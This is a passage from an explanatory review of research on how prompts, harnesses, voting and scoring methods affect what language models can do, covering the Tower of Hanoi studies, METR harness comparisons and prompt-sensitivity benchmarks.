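The look-up step shows why these last two assumptions matter. When two points in the log have the same tape position, they match with a score of exactly 1. After 1,000 tokens, a near miss can score about 0.9999999999995. Many models use 16-bit numbers, which carry two or three significant digits, so softmax would divide attention almost equally between the match and the near miss. However, Qiu and colleagues show that the number of bits required grows only with the logarithm of the length, so the precision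 need not be infinite.

This is consistent with the limits on hard prompts in the previous section. Those results concern a single pass or one exact answer text, whereas here the network can write as much as it needs before it answers. The theorem shows that fixed weights do not in themselves stop a prompt from specifying a new computation. It does not show whether the weights of any trained model allow this.

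### A trained model that follows 2,027 rules

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, tested gemini-1.5-pro-001, a model Google had already released. They took a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two tape symbols, which can imitate any other Turing machine, and converted it into a Lag system, a type of machine from 1963 that operates on a string of symbols. At each step, their Lag system finds the rule for the first two symbols, adds that rule's output to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. The conversion produced 2,027 rules over 262 symbols.

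Schuurmans and colleagues put all the rules into a system prompt, turned off random sampling, and sent Gemini the prompt with one pair of symbols at a time. After some experimentation, they found a prompt that got Gemini to give the correct output for all 2,027 rules. Every step of every computation on this machine applies one of those rules, so checking them all covers computations of any length, provided the model always returns the same output for the same input.

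This is good evidence that text can give a trained model a new procedure. The rule list was new, so Gemini almost certainly did not learn it in pretraining, and Schuurmans and colleagues did not change its weights.

But in each call the model only had to find one line in a long list and copy out the right-hand side. It never received more than two symbols of the string at once. A simple loop outside the model stored the string, moved the two-symbol window along it and added each output to the end. Schuurmans and colleagues treat this loop as a natural extension of ordinary text generation and therefore describe the model as unaided. However, ordinary chat software does not work this way, and without the loop the whole string would have to fit in the context window.

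The method is also extremely slow. Imitating one move to the right on the Turing machine's tape takes $n(n-1)^2 + 3n$ calls to the model, where $n$ is the number of symbols in the string. For 100 symbols that is 980,400 calls, each with the full rule list in the prompt.

Schuurmans and colleagues end with a conjecture they call extreme, that almost any language model with random weights is already a universal computer and training only makes its behaviour understandable to people. If they are right, users could learn almost nothing about how useful a model is from knowing that it is universal. Users need to know whether a model can follow a reasonable set of instructions for long enough to finish a task.

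### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported results that seemed to count against the second view. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, on puzzles of increasing size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of $n$ disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all from early 2025. They did well on small stacks, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero at around eight or nine disks.

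The researchers then put pseudocode for the standard recursive solution in the prompt, so a model only had to carry it out. Accuracy barely changed, and it still collapsed at about the same problem size. This is surprising if a prompt works like a program, because following a procedure should be easier than finding one.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiment had measured something else. At roughly ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the moves of a puzzle with at most 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before that point, but cites a replication in which a model stopped early and its output gave answer length as the reason. Another of Apple's puzzles, River Crossing, has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, yet the scoring counted these cases as failures. *Rethinking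 the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and they nearly always produced a correct one, though in only a few trials.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the unsolvable River Crossing cases. They also pointed out that the models usually made their first mistake early, within the first 100 or so of the 1,023 moves needed for ten disks. In River Crossing, the models failed with just three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve. DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight disks without random sampling but still solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles with it, so sampling was not the main cause of the failures either.

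These answers deal fairly well with the objection about output limits, but the test of supplied algorithms is weaker. The Tower of Hanoi is a textbook example, and models that can write a program for it gain little from receiving the algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues therefore repeated the test on a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping, and again found no improvement. But their pseudocode for that puzzle only describes trying each possible move and backtracking from dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to search for the right moves.

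Lawsen's test does not settle the matter either, because a model that can write a correct program may still be unable to carry it out. Together, the two papers suggest that these models had the algorithm but could not execute it reliably over hundreds of moves.

### Reliability over many steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured execution separately. Their prompt contained a made-up dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. The model then received words and had to keep a running sum of their values. The prompt supplied the facts and the plan, so the model only had to look up each word's number and add it to the total.

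If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. The length at which its chance of success drops to one half is then

$$H_{0.5} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

This gives about 69 steps if $p$ is 99%, 693 if it is 99.9%, and 6,931 if it is 99.99%. A model that seems nearly perfect on single steps can therefore fail on a long task, and a small improvement per step can let it handle tasks ten times as long.

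Without a chain of thought, Qwen3-32B got the first step right almost every time, but its accuracy over the whole task fell below 50% within 15 turns. DeepSeek-V3, also without a chain of thought, could not complete even four steps. Its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, completed more than 100 in a single response, while Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100.

Sinha and colleagues also found that errors were not independent. When they planted mistakes earlier in a conversation, models without a chain of thought made more mistakes later, but reasoning models did not.

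Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, returned to the Tower of Hanoi with a simpler algorithm. Their prompt specified that move $n$ should move the disk given by the lowest 1 in the binary form of $n$, so the models did not have to devise a method. They also shuffled the disk labels so that models could not reproduce a memorised solution. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still fell as the number of moves grew.

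They attribute this to attention. Hardmax would pick out exactly the right tokens, but in a trained model some attention goes to irrelevant ones, and the small errors add up until a wrong token wins. Their formula for the accuracy $a$ on a task of length $c$ is

$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is the incomplete gamma function, $\Gamma$ is here the ordinary gamma function, $r$ is a noise rate and $q$ is the number of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. It is the probability that a random error whose typical size grows in proportion to $c$ stays below a threshold. The curve remains close to 1 for short tasks and then drops, which can look like a sudden collapse of reasoning. It fitted most of their data on eight tasks.

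Raju and Netrapalli also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to add two long numbers. With a plain request, its errors followed no regular pattern, perhaps because it used different methods for different lengths. They then wrote a prompt that prescribed a digit-by-digit procedure and avoided the word "addition", and the errors matched the predicted curve. The prompt seems to have changed which computation the model carried out.

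One prompt for multiplication instructed the model to rewrite each number as a polynomial, so that a power of $x$ labelled each digit with its place. With this prompt, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. Instructions can therefore make each step more reliable, as well as determine what the steps are.

Later models get further on the puzzles. According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeed at block-stacking tasks, using their written reasoning as working memory. The reasoning grows by a constant number of tokens per step, as expected if a model executes a procedure line by line.

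Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the optimal strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and for Checker Jumping, and compared a single long response with a separate call for each move. Separate calls generally worked better, because each prompt contained only the strategy and the current position, with no earlier mistakes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes the same approach for 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the software collects answers until one is $k$ votes ahead of the rest. If the model is right with probability $p$ and its errors are independent, the vote picks the right move over a single rival with probability

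$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

If a model makes one error in 1,000 calls, a run of a million moves without voting is practically certain to fail. If each move is chosen only once it leads by three votes, the error rate per move falls to about one in a billion, and the run succeeds about 99.9% of the time.

Voting cannot help when a model is usually wrong about a particular move, because more votes only make the wrong answer more likely to win. Pushkin and Abbé found such moves in Checker Jumping, where o4-mini and GPT-5.2 handled most positions almost perfectly but failed more than half the time on a few. Asking for several moves ahead often exposed the mistake, and with this method GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers on each side, which take 323 moves. Different models struggled with different positions, so the difficulty came mostly from each model's weights rather than the puzzle.

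Code runs the loops and votes in these experiments, so the longest runs show what a model and code can do together. A model working alone in one context window is likely to make a mistake before it runs out of space. At ten tokens per step, a window of a million tokens holds about 100,000 steps. A model that cannot correct itself could make no more than about seven errors per million steps if it is to have an even chance of completing them all without a mistake. Within these limits of space and reliability, a prompt can make a fixed network carry out a procedure that is new to it.

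## The view that the limit belongs to the whole system and not to the model

In the longest Tower of Hanoi runs, ordinary code divided up the task and counted the votes, so the model did only part of the work. Many engineers regard this division of work as normal. Barbaste and colleagues define an agent as a model plus a harness. *Self-Harness* (2026), which describes a fixed model revising its own harness, counts instructions, tools and memory as parts of that harness. In this view, the limit that matters is that of the whole system, and it can change while the model's weights stay the same.

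Evaluators have their own reason to attribute the limit to the whole system. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out that publications often name only the model behind a benchmark score, although the harness also affects the score. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

Prompts and configuration files are also part of the system, so this view doesn't settle how much of a gain comes from their text.

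### Exact computation, missing facts and outside memory

Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by hand takes 400 single-digit products, plus the additions. If a model gets each product right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 400 right only 67% of the time. With a code interpreter, it can write one line of Python, and the harness returns the exact answer. The model still has to copy the numbers' 40 digits into the code correctly, but it no longer has to calculate the products or add them.

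Retrieval searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the model's input, which supplies facts that the weights lack. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. One question depended on who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original harness gave the small model Qwen3-8B two searches, but the second only restated the question, and the summary of the article on the producer, George Litto, was never found in 128 attempts. In a revised harness, the second search looked up what the first had identified. This search found the summary in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122.

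Retrieval helps less when a task requires a method rather than a fact. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave five models access to more than 500,000 solved mathematics problems and tested them on 200 new olympiad-level problems. Average accuracy rose from 34.1% to 38.8%, and a standard keyword search accounted for most of that gain.

Outside memory lets a system work with more text than fits in the model's context window. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a harness that stores a long input as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code to search or split the text, and it can call itself on individual pieces. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) reports a replication with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One level of self-calls improved accuracy on complex reasoning tasks but reduced it on simple look-ups. A second level also reduced accuracy,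 and running times rose sharply, in one case from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds.

### Splitting a long task into checked steps

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, its chance of completing 100 steps is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

A harness can raise this figure without changing the model. Suppose a test after each step catches nine mistakes in ten, and the model then tries again. The error rate per step falls to about 0.1%, and 100 steps succeed about 90% of the time. If no test is available, the harness can use the voting rule from the previous section and accept an answer once it leads by two votes. This raises the success rate over 100 steps to about 99% but takes roughly twice as many calls. Both calculations assume that errors are independent.

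The strongest example of this approach is MAKER, the system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. It completed the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi without an error using gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without special training for long reasoning. In each call, the model had to return one move and the resulting position. The system repeated the call for each step until one answer led by three votes, and the full run took more than three million calls.

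MAKER also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. About 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. Discarding long or misformatted answers helped mainly by reducing the number of steps on which the model made repeated mistakes, which voting cannot easily correct, though one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

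The cost depends on how finely the harness divides the task. For $s$ steps in total, $m$ steps per call, a required lead of $k$ votes and a cost $c$ per step, it is approximately

$$\text{cost} \approx \frac{c\,s\,k}{p^{\,m-1}(2p-1)}$$

where $p$ is the chance of getting one step right. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of $s$, so a longer task costs little more per step. But with $p$ at 99% and a million steps, going from one step per call to 1,000 multiplies the cost by more than 10,000, because nearly every long answer contains a mistake.

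MAKER's developers put the strategy in the prompt and chose how to divide the puzzle into steps, so the system did not have to work out how to solve it. A short program could have solved the same puzzle at almost no cost. The experiment shows that a system can be far more reliable than its model when someone can divide the task into steps that the model usually gets right. Many real tasks have no obvious division like this. The developers also tested a version in which models propose the division themselves, and they report promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

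### What more reasoning cannot add

Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, proposes a formal version of the system view. This is the work of a single author, a master's student at the University of Science and Technology of China. Liu separates the set $\mathcal{D}$ of all decision rules that a system's information and tools support from the smaller set $\mathcal{F}_s$ that it can carry out within a budget $s$ of tokens, time or money:

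$$\mathcal{F}_s \subseteq \mathcal{D}$$

More reasoning can bring more of $\mathcal{D}$ within reach. New evidence or new tools can enlarge $\mathcal{D}$ itself.

The simplest case involves two tasks that look identical to the system but have opposite correct answers. Suppose the answer is "yes" for the first task and "no" for the second, and the system answers "yes" with probability $q$. It receives the same input both times, so $q$ is the same for both tasks, and its average accuracy is

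$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Longer reasoning may change $q$, but the average stays at 50%.

For example, two software projects could have identical code but publish releases from different branches, one from "main" and the other from "stable". An agent that sees only the code cannot know which branch to use. The instruction "think carefully about the branch" would be the same in both projects, so it would not help. One line in each project's AGENTS.md naming the right branch would solve the problem. Text can therefore enlarge $\mathcal{D}$ when it contains information that the system could not otherwise obtain.

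The theorem is close to self-evident, and it applies only when the system cannot tell the tasks apart. A model that fails at a logic puzzle usually has all the information it needs, and the theorem then sets no limit on what more reasoning could achieve. The classification also depends on what a tool does in a particular system. Liu counts retrieval as an enlargement if it reveals something new, but as reasoning if it only filters evidence the system already had.

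Liu also proves that a system with a larger $\mathcal{D}$ can do worse on the same budget, because carrying out the new rules may use too much of the budget, or the new rules may displace useful old ones. Wang's second level of recursive calls may be a practical example of this.

### The same model in different harnesses

In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a comparison in which the best commercial harnesses did not clearly outperform simple ones. We would expect a clear advantage if harnesses mattered as much as this view suggests. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. It normally uses two harnesses of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a plain loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and continues. Triframe adds an adviser before each action,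 generates several candidate actions and executes the highest-rated one.

METR ran Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and METR's ReAct harness, and GPT-5 in both Codex and METR's Triframe harness. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Claude Code and Codex have much more elaborate prompts than METR's harnesses, so the extra text did not produce a measurable gain here either.

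METR's tests run without a human, whereas people usually check in on Claude Code and Codex as they work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. METR thinks small changes to its setup, such as a prompt that discourages giving up early, might improve the results moderately. A higher token limit probably would not have helped much, since quadrupling Claude Code's limit to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon.

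Larger comparisons with other harnesses mostly agree. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran seven models on a set of difficult tasks in three harnesses. Each harness did best with at least one model, but no two harnesses differed when averaged across models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 programming tasks. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The harness had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

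*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a preregistered study, found large differences between three harnesses on questions that may require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.7, the choice of harness changed accuracy by up to 28 percentage points on the harder questions. A design with separate planning, acting and rating agents outperformed ReAct on these questions for Anthropic's models, but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5.

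Some reported differences between harnesses come partly from noise or setup. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), switching harnesses changed one model's score by up to 27 points on 15 customer-service tasks, but rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same harness moved its score from 73% to 87%. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to a benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Such a gap mostly reflects whether the harness worked properly with the test.

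Anthropic has reported better results with elaborate harnesses. In March 2026, an engineer there described a harness with three agents: a planner that expands a short request into a specification, a generator that writes the code, and an evaluator that clicks through the running program and reports faults. The engineer asked for a tool for making simple video games. Opus 4.5 working alone produced a program that first seemed to meet expectations, but the game did not respond to the controls. With the full harness, the model produced a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost.

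This was a single comparison, judged by the person who built the harness, and the two runs had very different budgets. It does not conflict with METR's result, because METR compared harnesses with similar basic tools and initially gave each model the same number of tokens in both harnesses. Anthropic's evaluator also added new information, because it used the program and found faults that the generator had missed.

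The engineer found that a better model can make parts of a harness unnecessary. An earlier version of the harness regularly cleared the context window and started a new session from a hand-off file, because Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Opus 4.5 largely didn't do this, so the engineer removed the resets. With Opus 4.6, the harness no longer had to divide the work into short stages either. The evaluator remained useful only for work at the edge of what the model could do alone.

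Published scores on SWE-bench, an older set of software tasks, show a similar trend. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the harness, and a narrower range of 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The GAIA results are a counterexample, because the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from a structured harness on the harder questions.

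### Automatic harness search

Since early 2026, researchers have also used coding agents to improve harnesses. In Lee and colleagues' system, Meta-Harness, an agent reads the code, scores and logs of earlier harnesses, writes a new one, tests it and repeats. The model that performs the tasks stays fixed. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Opus 4.6 solved 76.4% with a harness found this way, compared with 74.7% with the better of the two hand-built harnesses the search started from.

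Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, so the new harness may be partly tailored to those tasks. But for text classification they used separate test questions, on which their harness scored 48.6% and the best hand-designed method scored 40.9%. Their harness also scored higher on average across nine datasets that the search had not used.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, also objected that a search runs the model many times, and that giving a model several attempts raises its score even without a search. They therefore gave each method a budget of five rounds on a corrected version of Terminal-Bench and averaged the results over three models. Without access to the benchmark's tests, the original harness scored 68.2%, harness search scored 67.4%, and five independent attempts, from which the model picked the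 best, scored 72.3%. When they searched on 45 tasks, chose a harness on 10 more and tested it on the remaining 34, the average gain was zero.

The result was very different on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small visual games whose rules the player has to discover. The model could revise its harness while playing each game. With the same limit of 2,000 actions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 out of 100 in a fixed harness, 59.3 when it could write its own notes, and 77.5 when it could also write skills and tools. One tool the models wrote compared successive screens to show what had changed. GPT-5.6 Terra's score on one game rose from 11.8 to 100.

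These gains came from adapting to individual games, so they do not show that the search found a better general-purpose harness. A stronger model could also overcome much of the difficulty. The harness on which Wang and colleagues based their experiment had already scored perfectly on all 25 public games with the later Claude Opus 5.0.

### Why the gain depends on the task

Wang and colleagues suggest that a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that current models can solve. The remaining failures may come from the model's reasoning, which a new harness would not improve much. An unfamiliar game leaves more room for improvement because the player can record what it learns and build tools that fit the rules.

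*WHALE* (2026) found the same contrast when it combined harness search with training. For questions that required searching, improving the harness alone matched the best accuracy from training alone. In mathematics, harness search produced almost no improvement until a small amount of training had changed the weights.

The choice of harness can change which model looks best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models agree across harnesses, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was 0.85 for a benchmark on reproducing scientific results and 0.15 for one on using websites, though the second estimate is very uncertain. On a website, the harness determines how much of each page the model sees and which actions it can take, which may be why it matters more there.

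Even a large gain may come mostly from elicitation, which means drawing out abilities the model already has. Kim and colleagues used Lee and colleagues' search method to find a new harness for LawBench, where a model has to name the criminal charges in a case. They gave GPT-OSS-20B 64 attempts at each of 100 cases. The new harness raised average accuracy by 25 percentage points, but 21 of those points came from cases that the model had already solved at least once with the old harness. With the new harness, the model solved seven cases that it had never solved with the old one, and failed to solve four that it had.

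With the original harness, the model solved 70.7% of the hardest HotpotQA questions at least once in 128 attempts, compared with between 70.7% and 73.2% with the revised harnesses. The larger Qwen3-32B solved 78.1% with the original harness. Even a search that focused on hard questions made success more frequent but did not increase the number of questions solved. New harnesses helped more on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps, raising the share of hard tasks solved at least once from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%.

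### What text can do without new code

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) tests how much each part of a harness contributes, which is rare. An automatic search revised a simple harness for GPT-5.4 over ten rounds on Terminal-Bench 2. Researchers then added each revised part separately to the original harness.

| Revised part added to the original harness | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 69.7% |
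| System prompt | 67.4% |
| Middleware (code that runs at set points in the loop) | 71.9% |
| Tools | 73.0% |
| Long-term memory | 75.3% |
| All four | 77.0% |

The revised system prompt, with 79 lines of general working rules, was the only part that lowered the score, but the drop was about two tasks out of 89 and may be chance. The paper concludes that the gain comes from the other three parts. However, one of those parts, the memory, was also text, with 12 lessons about borderline cases. Specific lessons seem to have helped where general rules did not, though they came from the same tasks that the researchers used for scoring. On a different set of programming tasks, the complete revised harness solved 75.6% and the original solved 75.2%.

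In the HotpotQA example, both harnesses had the same search engine and could use it twice. The improvement came from writing a better second query. A sentence in a prompt might have achieved much of this, though Kim and colleagues did not test that change separately.

A configuration file can contain an instruction to use a tool, but it cannot provide the tool. "Run the tests after every change" has no effect in a chat program without a command line. Similarly, developers can use AGENTS.md to tell a model to keep notes, but only the harness can save those notes between sessions.

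A command line reduces this difference. If the harness lets a model write and run programs, a configuration file can describe a tool that does not yet exist, and the model can build it, much as the models did in ARC-AGI-3. The text still depends on what the harness permits. For example, instructions in AGENTS.md cannot open a network connection if the sandbox blocks network access.

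## Whether rewording a prompt changes ability or only the score

Edits that add nothing to a prompt's content have sometimes changed scores far more than the new system prompt did in the last experiment. For some models, changing a separator or the capitalization has changed accuracy by tens of percentage points. Either such edits change these models' ability, or a score from a single prompt is a poor measure of it.

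### Measures of prompt sensitivity

To measure prompt sensitivity, researchers write several versions of a prompt with the same meaning, run the same questions through each and compare the results. If $A_1, \dots, A_n$ are a model's accuracies with $n$ versions, the spread is

$$\text{spread} = \max_i A_i - \min_i A_i$$

The spread depends on how many versions of a prompt the researchers try, because trying another version can widen it but never narrow it. Many papers therefore report the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average.

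Wording can also change which model comes out ahead. Spearman's rank correlation measures this by comparing the order of $K$ models under two prompts. If $d_k$ is the difference between model $k$'s two ranks, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses. With only four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers it to 0.8.

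### Findings from 2023 and 2024

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the formatting of prompts: separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. They tested 53 tasks with ten random formats each and found a median spread in accuracy of 7.5 percentage points. The largest spread, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. The effect persisted in larger models, with more examples in the prompt, and after instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions).

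The best prompt format for one model was often not the best for another, so the choice of format could determine which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one format, changing the format gave the other model a lead of at least two points about 14% of the time.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions for 39 tasks and tested 20 models across 6.5 million test instances. The rewording changed both the models' scores and their ranking. They recommend averaging over many prompts to measure robustness, but comparing models on their best prompts when choosing one for a product. The best-prompt score is closer than the average to what a model can do with a suitable prompt.

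Sclar and colleagues mostly compared the probabilities that the model gave to the valid options and counted the most probable one as its answer, instead of having the model write one. Later work suggests that this scoring method caused much of the variation.

### How scoring creates false errors

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. They first scored multiple-choice questions by log-likelihood, which takes the option letter with the highest next-token probability as the model's answer. One template asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction starts its reply with "I", so the letters A to D all have low probabilities as the next token, and the most probable of them may not match the answer the model would have written.

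Rigid rules can also score written answers incorrectly. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the scoring software counted the words an answer shared with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" got only half marks when the reference was "50 years".

Hua and colleagues then let the models write their answers and had Gemini 2.0 Flash, another language model, compare each answer with the reference. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring had ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini judged the written answers, Gemma-2's accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The lowest log-likelihood score was no better than random guessing among four options, so someone who used only that template could have concluded that Gemma-2 was unable to answer the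 questions.

The table gives the average rank correlation between templates under both methods. The last column comes from human markers, who checked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid scoring | Rank correlation, model as judge | Questions with the same result on all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
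| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | not available | 0.81 | 88% |

The correlations in the first three rows cover the four open models in the study. For MATH, the rules use algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions, and they were as stable as the judge, so good scoring doesn't require a language model.

Hua and colleagues also tested two older models. For one of them, Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the judge cut the standard deviation of accuracy from 14 points to 1.8 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%. The early findings may therefore result as much from scoring as from the weaknesses of early models. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found that log-likelihood scoring still rewards particular phrasings, even in open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters.

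However, Hua and colleagues used only small or inexpensive models, none newer than April 2025, and they changed the template around each question but not the question itself. Their human markers also found more variation than the averages suggest. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemma-2 was right with every template or wrong with every template on only 52% of the sample, even though its overall accuracy varied little. Guessing probably explains some of this inconsistency, but if Gemma-2 had guessed afresh each time, all 12 results would have agreed on only about 3% of the questions.

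*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives an example with both a formatting error and a real one. The prompt described a 72-year-old smoker with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and asked for a reply with the keys "answer" and "explanation". After a change to the prompt's vocabulary, the diagnosis was still right, but the model used the key "My answer is", so software that looks for "answer" would find nothing. After a change to the sentence structure, the model gave the wrong diagnosis, an error that no scoring method would fix.

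Alkaeed concludes that medical models are unreliable when prompts are reworded. But the study used old or small models, such as GPT-3.5 and BioBERT, and some of its substitutions change the meaning. One replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body's sounds) with "stethoscope" (the instrument used).

### Whether the judge is stable

A language model that replaces rigid scoring rules may itself be sensitive to how its instructions are worded. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested this on 25 judges. Each judge received an item twice with one instruction and twice with a reworded instruction. The researchers subtracted the judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts from its agreement across wordings. If a judge gave the same verdict 96% of the time on identical prompts but only 91% of the time across wordings, rewording would account for a five-point drop.

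Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the reduction exceeded the study's own threshold for a meaningful effect. The largest reduction, about three times the next largest, was in rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. In an earlier version of the benchmark, one template reversed the meaning of the answers, which made every judge look less stable than it was.

This does not overturn the result of Hua and colleagues. Their judge was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the reply matched it, whereas the judges in *JudgeSense* had to assess truth or quality on their own. Hua and colleagues also gave the judge the same instructions for all 12 templates of a benchmark, so a poorly worded instruction might have shifted all the scores but would probably not have made them more alike. Their judge agreed closely with the human markers, though less closely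 on NarrativeQA.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

The GPQA result fits a larger study that reworded the questions themselves. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrases of factual and mathematical questions, with random sampling turned off. Human annotators checked a sample of about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the paraphrase preserved the meaning in 92% to 98% of cases, so a change of meaning may explain a few of the differences in the models' answers.

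Rewording the prompt typically changed average accuracy by no more than five percentage points. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wording and 37.4% on average across all wordings. But on 30% of the questions, its results varied across wordings, for example from right to wrong or unanswered. The average stayed stable because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

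Faghih and colleagues treat the share of questions that a model gets right with at least one wording of the prompt as an estimate of its latent knowledge, and the share it gets right with every wording as its reliable knowledge. The usual single-prompt score lies between the two, and in some cases it was about 30 points below the first.

The at-least-one measure works like pass@k with different wordings in place of repeated attempts, so lucky guesses also raise it. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that makes a new random guess for each of 12 wordings has a 97% chance of getting at least one right. Most questions in this study require a written answer, so luck matters less, but the measure still rises as researchers add more wordings.

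Faghih and colleagues also had models paraphrase each question before answering it. Six of seven models then answered more SimpleQA questions correctly, which the researchers interpret as recovering latent knowledge. But the new prompt seems mainly to have made GPT-3.5 more willing to answer. It declined far fewer questions, and its correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% of all questions while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Among the questions it attempted, the share it got right fell from 19% to 15%. GPT-4.1's results fit the latent knowledge interpretation better, since its correct answers rose by 2.4 points while its wrong answers hardly changed.

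### Causes inside the network

Sensitivity does not come only from scoring, because rewording also changes what happens inside the network. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured how combinations of words in a question affect the model's score for the right answer. Let $v$ be the log-odds of that answer when the model sees only certain words and the rest are masked. The joint effect of "green" and "hand", which together can mean a beginner, is then

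$$I = v(\text{green, hand}) - v(\text{green}) - v(\text{hand}) + v(\text{neither})$$

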